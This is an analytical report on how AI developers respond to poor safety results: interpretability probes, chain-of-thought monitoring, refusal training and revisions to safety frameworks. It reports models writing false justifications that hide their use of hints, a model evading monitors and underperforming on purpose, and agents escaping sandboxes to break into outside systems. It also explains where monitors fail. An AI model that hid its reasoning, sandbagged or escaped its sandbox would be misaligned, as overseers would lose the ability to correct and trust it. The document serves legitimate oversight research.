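Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind team's experiment was not a good test of autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that broke all of a model's activations down into readable concepts, might not produce a better detector of harmful intent than a linear probe. He thinks interpretability is most useful where nobody can collect clean, labelled examples of what they want to detect. A linear probe can't be trained without such examples, and the DeepMind team had thousands of them.

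A member of the team replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for the decision. He argued that if researchers justify a method by its usefulness, it should be useful for important tasks, such as detecting harmful intent. Marks seems right that the result is weak evidence about whether the autoencoders had found real concepts. But a developer choosing a monitor mainly needs to know which detector works better, and the result showed that clearly.

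Other researchers kept trying the technique in 2025. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used it to look for misleading patterns and poor-quality data, and found that simple methods did about as well. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a good alternative. Two members of the DeepMind team co-authored the study, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

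Smith and colleagues mention results from two other organisations. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting deception. Anthropic found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology because they could combine evidence from a whole prompt, though the DeepMind team suspects that a better-designed probe would have matched them. Marks and his colleagues used autoencoders in an "auditing game", in which investigators tried to discover what was wrong with a model. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative there too.

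The true features of a real model are unknown, so a 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its input fairly well from mostly the wrong concepts. Results on artificial data may not hold for real models, but the study comes much closer to testing Marks's question than the harmful-intent experiment did.

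Probes, meanwhile, are now in everyday use. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring now uses activation probes to look for suspicious patterns inside its models. The DeepMind team had recommended linear probes for this kind of monitoring, which takes little compute.

### The hint experiment and the replies to it

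Reading a model's chain of thought is the most important example of a method that developers kept. In a joint paper in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from several developers and outside organisations argued for more investment in it (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers train models could easily weaken it.

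Three months earlier, Anthropic had published discouraging results from tests in which its researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer. In such tests, the hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or hidden data that lists A as correct. If the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

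In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote a false justification for the answer instead of saying they had used the hint. A reader who trusted the written reasoning would have thought the model had made an honest mistake.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replied that these hints were too easy. A model can use "the professor says A" without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason for the hint to appear in its reasoning. Planning sabotage is much harder and probably requires written notes. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult work, and asking whether it reveals enough to catch the behaviour.

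To test this, METR first repeated an earlier Anthropic experiment and got the same result. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems, which a model was unlikely to get right by guessing. It also wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a puzzle. For each hint, METR checked whether the model could work out the answer without writing any reasoning.

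When the hint was too hard for that, the models almost always showed their working. METR examined 21,272 such cases and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. It also had OpenAI's o3 read each chain of thought and judge whether the model had used a hint. This monitor caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. Even with easy hints, which the models often failed to mention, it caught about 99%.

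These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The models usually ignored the hints, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them pay attention, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the hints more often. The test also used a harmless behavior, taking a hint, as a proxy for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, a monitor would wrongly flag 38,000 of every million honest tasks, so it can pick out cases for closer inspection but could not be allowed to stop work by itself.

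Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), criticise the scoring of the hint experiments. They argue that a chain of thought leaves things out because it compresses a large calculation into a short text, and that an incomplete account is not necessarily false. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The criticism is fair for omissions, but it doesn't apply to the invented justifications in Anthropic's second experiment.

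Anthropic's results disproved the claim that a chain of thought is a complete and honest report of a model's reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring requires only the weaker claim that the chain usually reveals reasoning the model has to write down, and METR's results supported that claim for the models of 2025. Continuing to use monitoring was defensible at that point, as long as models still needed to write down their difficult reasoning.

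### GPT-6 Astra becomes harder to monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests of how well a monitor can tell what a model did. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Two large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced this advantage, though OpenAI warned that much larger ones might. OpenAI was fairly optimistic, writing that chain-of-thought monitoring "could be a load-bearing layer" in controlling future systems. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported another encouraging result, since a model that can't shape its own reasoning will find it hard to hide anything there.

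Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything, Astra's reasoning contained less information useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. This was mostly because Astra wrote less and left out the relevant evidence, and the gap narrowed but did not close when it reasoned at greater length. In one set of health questions, OpenAI changed the prompt in a way that affected Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave plausible reasons unrelated to the change, much the same fault as in the hint experiment.

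Astra had also become far better at controlling its reasoning, so the reassuring result from March was out of date within six months. OpenAI tests this control by giving models instructions about the style or content of their chain of thought. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

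For the system card, UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, expressed as the time the problem would take a person. The figure was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. METR's defence of the method applies only to work that a model can't do without written reasoning. If the measurement is even roughly right, Astra can do considerably more than Sol without it.

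OpenAI then instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. Monitors that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly all of the sabotage in some tests, although Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's own monitoring system or avoided its most urgent alert. OpenAI was much less successful at detecting deliberate underperformance, which means pretending to be less capable than it is. It concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". That matters for every other result in the system card, because a model that can underperform on purpose can lower its score on a capability test.

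Astra showed no sign of being able to hide long, complicated reasoning in innocent-looking text, so tasks that need such reasoning should still be visible. A monitor given only the model's actions also did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI says that in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding its misbehaviour, not because it was less likely to try.

### Whether OpenAI narrowed its claim openly

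When OpenAI released Astra, it expanded monitoring beyond its own use to include customers' use of Astra with tools. The monitors read actions and outputs as well as the chain of thought. But the September documents described monitoring as "an additional layer of protection" and named the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard. They also said developers need ways to check a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

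OpenAI narrowed the claim openly. Its safety summary for the launch listed the fall in monitorability among the seven points at the top, alongside the model's improvements. The company had also published many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of older models, so outsiders can follow the trend. It disclosed much less about GPT-4o's sycophancy.

OpenAI was less clear about how much worse monitoring would have to get before it stopped. It says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well, but it gives no figure for the limit, so the next test has no published pass mark.

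OpenAI says it was confident in releasing Astra because the model behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. But Apollo Research, which ran some of the outside tests, found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high setting included a remark that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. As chains of thought become less informative, it also gets harder to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Weaker monitoring therefore made it harder to verify the good behaviour that OpenAI was relying on to compensate for that weakness.

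The wider monitoring system has still produced some useful results. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when they originally broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew the incident well when it designed the system. An incident in September is stronger evidence. An agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the network restrictions, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much monitoring the chain of thought contributed, since the system also monitors the model's actions and internal activity.

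In at least one test, reading the chain of thought made a monitor worse. Exame reports that UK AISI used a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. These figures need caution because OpenAI does not explain the difference in its system card or say how many records UK AISI used. A well-written excuse may have misled the monitor. UK AISI also points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. It had to use an OpenAI model because OpenAI had temporarily barred it from processing the full reasoning with other developers' models. UK AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective.

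OpenAI concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, found that better language models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published three weeks later, also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

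This case counts as continued use, with the claim partly withdrawn. Extending monitoring to more of Astra's work was sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not address the finding that Astra's reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that might reverse the change, and for alternatives based on a model's internal activity. Until one of these passes a comparable test, dropping chain-of-thought monitoring would give up evidence that is often useful.

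### Refusal training and filters

Developers have also kept using refusal training and filters, although later tests have repeatedly shown that they protect less than the first results suggested. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and government testers found ways to bypass both OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters. In each case, the company made or promised fixes and kept using the method.

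A refusal rate goes out of date because attackers adapt. For Astra's launch, OpenAI tested models on jailbreaks that automated attackers had designed to defeat its earlier models. Astra did better than those models, which OpenAI says is to be expected. The comparison favours Astra because nobody had yet selected attacks for their success against it. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the jailbreaks from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. This checks whether Astra learned something general, but the attacks still predate Astra, and its score will probably fall once people have spent a few months trying to jailbreak it.

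OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which an attacker can see the model's replies and change tactics, which is closer to what a determined person would do. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, so the training seems to have improved the model and not just its score on familiar attacks.

The improvement was large for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's internal tests, Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. Astra still failed against about 2 in every 1,000, which is excellent for one user, but many attacks could still succeed when millions of people use agents every day.

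OpenAI tests refusals with the filters switched off and says that the filters and other safeguards make successful misuse much harder. It does not claim that refusal training is enough on its own. A partial defence can still be useful because it stops careless users and slows skilled ones, though its value depends on whether the other safeguards fail on the same requests. A bad test result for one safeguard is therefore a reason to repair it or add another, and hardly ever a reason to remove it.

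### What the dropped methods had in common

| Method | Claim | What tests found | Response | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text detector | Can sometimes recognise AI-written text | 26% detection and 9% false alarms | Withdrawn after less than six months | None ready |
| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Break a model's activations down into readable concepts | Worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent | Basic research put aside; kept for exploring data | Linear probes, which were cheaper and better |
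| Chain-of-thought monitoring at OpenAI | Can reveal misbehaviour; perhaps a "load-bearing" safeguard | Hints often went unmentioned; Astra was less monitorable than Sol | Claim narrowed; monitoring extended | Probes and action monitoring, which cover only part of the job |
| Refusal training and filters | Block most harmful requests | New attacks kept getting through | Repaired and kept | None |

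Developers can drop a method more easily when they have a cheap substitute. The DeepMind team had the linear probe, which did the same job better for less money. OpenAI has no such substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. Monitoring a model's actions can catch open sabotage, but it can't reliably distinguish deliberate underperformance from a genuine failure. A substitute isn't essential, though, because OpenAI withdrew its text detector without one.

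A method is also easier to drop if it is separate from the product. OpenAI could delete the detector's web page without changing ChatGPT, and the DeepMind researchers could move to other projects without affecting any customer. Refusal training, by contrast, is part of the model, and the model uses its chain of thought to solve difficult problems, so the chain of thought would be there whether or not anyone monitored it. OpenAI's planned sexual-content mode could not work without age checks. The company shelved the mode amid reports of errors in those checks, but kept estimating users' ages for other purposes.

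Narrow claims are easier to abandon because a single test can refute them. A test can show whether a detector recognises AI-written text, and the DeepMind team's specific prediction about unfamiliar jailbreaks turned out to be wrong. Almost no result could refute the claim that monitoring is "an additional layer", since even a poor monitor catches something. That claim may be accurate, but it gives the developer no point at which to stop relying on monitoring.

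This comparison rests on four methods, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The dropped methods had several of these features at once, so it is unclear which feature mattered most. Neither the text detector nor the sparse autoencoders seem to have been protecting a product that customers depended on, so dropping them exposed nobody to a new danger. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if a safeguard it relied on every day turned out not to work.

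## When the developer changes its safety rules instead

After a bad test result, a developer can also leave the model or safety method alone and change the rule it broke, usually by rewriting its safety framework.

A developer can change its safety rules by loosening a threshold. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, quotes the old and new versions of a Google DeepMind threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Before September 2025, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version drops the number, which gives DeepMind more room for judgement. It also drops the word "can", so a test showing that a model could cause the speed-up no longer seems to be enough.

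A developer can also keep a risk threshold but weaken what happens when a model reaches it. In its old framework, Meta said it would not release a model rated "high" risk. In April 2026 it changed the heading of this rule from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and noted the change in its changelog. The practical change may be smaller than the headings suggest, because staff already had to reduce the risk to moderate under the old rule, and the new one still rules out external deployment unless Meta has strong evidence that the safeguards will withstand attack. But Meta previously had to bring the risk down before release, while the decision now depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

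Some developers keep a safety rule's wording but reinterpret it. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Developers can also add an exception that depends on what their rivals do.

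### How much developers disclose when they revise a framework

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company had to publish, or the consequences of a result.

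Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account merely named the commitment or the group it belonged to. For example, Microsoft halved how often it promised to discuss improvements to its framework, from every six months to every twelve, and its changelog said only that it was "adjusting the update cadence". A change was "silent" if the account did not mention it even in this general way. This gives two rates:

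strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog clearly describes four of them, refers vaguely to three and omits the other three. The strict rate is (3 + 3)/10, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 3/10, or 30%.

The real figures were close to this. Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% (95% interval 59 to 69) and the lenient rate was 30% (26 to 35). The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, so Zhu had to leave it out of both rates.

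Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 such changes, and in 75% of them the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Excluding changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another lowers the figure to 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, which neither percentage includes. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes.

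Companies were also less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a change about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they weakened a promise.

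Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision in more than 14,000 words, but 67% of the changes still counted as silent on the strict measure. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, works better, though it doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic published one for its next, much smaller revision, and it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned.

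The study has serious limits. Zhu, the only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Versions of Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and no second person coded anything independently. The models' coding was consistent on which changes were material, but much less so on whether a company had fully or only partially announced them. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to cite. But the strict rate is 49% if all the changes in a section are treated as one change and a single clear announcement is enough to count them all as announced.

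Zhu measured how frameworks change and how openly companies describe the changes, but did not test whether a bad evaluation caused any of them. The 75% is therefore not a count of companies that changed their rules to avoid the consequences of a failed test. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive, because changelog writers may simply be more inclined to describe what they have added.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

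Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed it to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it became able to build models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower ones. Zhu classifies the change as silent. In the changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

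The narrower duties were still demanding. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that reached certain thresholds needed stricter protections, called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not provide them immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were also inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

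Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed these duties. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither condition applies if several companies with such models are close together and one of them can't make that argument.

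Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, the company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

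The first reason does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the pause. Version 2.2 already had a rule for ambiguous tests: if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty therefore made the old policy burdensome but still workable. The third reason has a similar gap, because a company that cannot build a safeguard can still stop, and the pause was meant for that situation.

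The case for version 3.0 depends on another argument, made in the policy's introduction. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses influence and the ability to do useful safety research. This could be true, but it is a forecast of what rivals and governments would do, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen".

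No known failed test prompted the change. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2025, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It would not by itself have forced a pause. The next thresholds called for a higher level, ASL-4, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Anthropic changed the rule before it had stopped anything, when the company could see that stricter requirements were getting close.

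Anthropic openly announced that it had removed the pause, but it was much less clear about the details. Zhu counts 86 material changes, of which Anthropic did not announce 58 by a strict measure, or 27 by a lenient one. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list had a single entry, cyberattacks, and version 3.0's table of thresholds has no row for them. Five months later, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. The old promise only required Anthropic to keep investigating the risk, so keeping it might not have prevented the break-ins, but readers could not tell from the announcement of the new rules that the promise had been removed.

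Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the new one in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Karnofsky's admission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic did not formally break them, because the old policy set out how it could be changed. But people had relied on what employees told them, and they have good reason to trust the next promise less.

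In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky makes a better argument for the change. He says that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a rule with a milder consequence could lead to more honest testing. The company would also do less in response to the results.

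Version 3.0 added a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a duty to get an outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. These duties make a decision to go ahead easier to see and criticise, but they do not prevent it. Anthropic also clarified that it may pause even when the policy does not require it. The pause it announced in November 2026, which Amodei called proactive, looks like a use of that freedom.

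### Exceptions for what rivals do

Developers had made safety rules depend on competitors before 2026. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much its model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Zhu found nothing like this in DeepMind's previous version.

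The argument for these exceptions rests on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model creates. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anybody make a biological weapon. A terrorist can use that model, so strict filters on a second, equally capable model would hinder legitimate researchers without stopping the terrorist.

This reasoning works for misuse, where an attacker needs only one unprotected model, but it works badly for models that misbehave by themselves. If two companies each run agents that may break into other people's computers, the second company's agents add to the number of break-ins. Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind, so a rival's carelessness would have been a poor excuse for any of the developers involved.

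One company's use of its exception can also lead others to use theirs. If three companies have such a clause and one releases a poorly protected model, the other two may lower their safeguards, and each reduction then helps to justify the next. The companies have added some checks against this. Under its old footnote, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

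### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the launch that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to put safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

The argument was about which safeguards the High rating required. OpenAI had prepared several against misuse by customers, including monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions. The framework also has safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the High rating required these too and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

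OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. According to the safety report, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts agreed.

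The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher adds that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, though Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project's tracking.

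OpenAI handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently in the same launch. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High cyber threshold but treated it as High anyway. It also had no definitive measure of autonomy, but concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to require misalignment safeguards. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it would have applied those safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

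OpenAI published the clarification together with the first model that benefited from it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had always meant the rule in the narrower sense or was changing it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework a month earlier.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53. This California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for its internal use of models, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company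 has...* (2026). The break-in shows why such safeguards matter, but it does not settle what the wording meant in February.

Google had a similar dispute the same month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that a new version of Google's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said it had done more.

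### What the law requires when a framework changes

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must review their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

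Neither set of rules requires a list of every commitment that changed. A developer can comply by writing that it has made its safeguards "more flexible". Sentences like that left many changes in Zhu's study only partially announced. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference means little, but there is no sign that the law made companies clearer. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

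SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for weakening it first. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summarised the law's demands as adopting a plan of your choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". A company that expects to break its own rule therefore has a legal reason to rewrite it beforehand. Any fine would be modest, though, since Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation.

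Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic further reduced its legal risk by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. If so, California would never have enforced the promise to pause, and Anthropic could drop that promise two months later without violating the compliance framework. Zhu could not check the framework's changelog because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions.

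### How to tell learning from evasion

Companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, before they had much evidence about the dangers they were trying to control. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat programs then, but by 2026 could write and run code and use computers. Some of the early rules were bound to be wrong, so a company that never revised them would be testing for the wrong things.

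Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its safety policy is a fairly good example of learning. The policy had required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished one set three days late. It disclosed the delay, explained that the short interval led to rushed tests, and extended the interval to six months. The new rule was easier for the company to meet, but the breach was trivial and outsiders could judge the reason for themselves.

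A change to safety rules is most credible when the developer makes it before knowing which model will benefit. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it activated the ASL-3 protections that same month. It made the revision openly, publishing a redline and calling the change minor. Anthropic may also have been right that no company could yet stop such insiders, but it reached that conclusion just as the standard was about to apply, which makes the change look more like an adjustment to what it could manage.

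The disclosure should let a reader find every weakened promise without comparing the old and new rules line by line. Announcing a change openly lets other people argue about it while the developer can still reverse it, but doesn't prove that the change is wise, as Meta's clearly announced change to its "high" risk rule illustrates.

A developer's stated reason for changing a safety rule should be one it would have accepted if the model had passed. Of the cases here, xAI's looks most like evasion. xAI probably would not have declared its honesty threshold irrelevant to coding models if Grok Code Fast 1 had scored well. The reason is also weak because a coding agent that lies about its work can do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical threshold with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable, and it published no account of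 the revision.

The new rules also differ in what would stop a launch. Under Meta's, a high-risk model stays unreleased if attackers can still get past its safeguards, which testers can check. As OpenAI interprets its framework, the misalignment safeguards depend on a kind of autonomy that the company cannot yet measure directly. Anthropic's new promise to delay applies when the company is ahead, so keeping it could require a sacrifice, but Anthropic itself judges whether it still has a lead.

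The best evidence comes from cases where a rule conflicts with what the developer wants to do. For example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, in keeping with the stricter launch rules it had promised after the GPT-4o episode.

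## What predicts withdrawal across many cases

OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, but one case can't show how often frontier developers do this or what makes it likely. No known study counts how they respond to negative evaluations, though researchers have counted what happened after bad results in other fields, including face analysis software, government algorithms, medical devices, ordinary software and scientific papers. This evidence is indirect, because a city council or a maker of hospital equipment has different reasons to stop than an AI company. Much of it also concerns repair rather than withdrawal.

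### The follow-up to the Gender Shades audit

Gender Shades was a 2018 audit of commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament that were more balanced by sex and skin tone than the usual test sets. All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women.

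*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

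IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. These counts seem to start on 19 December 2017, when the researchers privately sent the companies a draft that didn't name them. They can't start on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times named the companies, because IBM already had results from its new version when Buolamwini presented the audit on 24 February. The delays after the article were 14, 137 and 138 days, so IBM probably did most of its work before it was publicly named, perhaps because it knew publication was coming.

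The case that naming companies had an effect rests on a comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name and which performed in August 2018 much as the named companies had a year earlier. The gap between Amazon's best and worst groups was about 31 points, close to the gaps of 34.4 points at IBM and 33.7 at Megvii before the audit. By August 2018, IBM had cut its gap to 16.7 points and Megvii to 3.6.

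But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much they had improved without being named. The calculation would be:

effect of naming = improvement at named companies − improvement at unnamed companies

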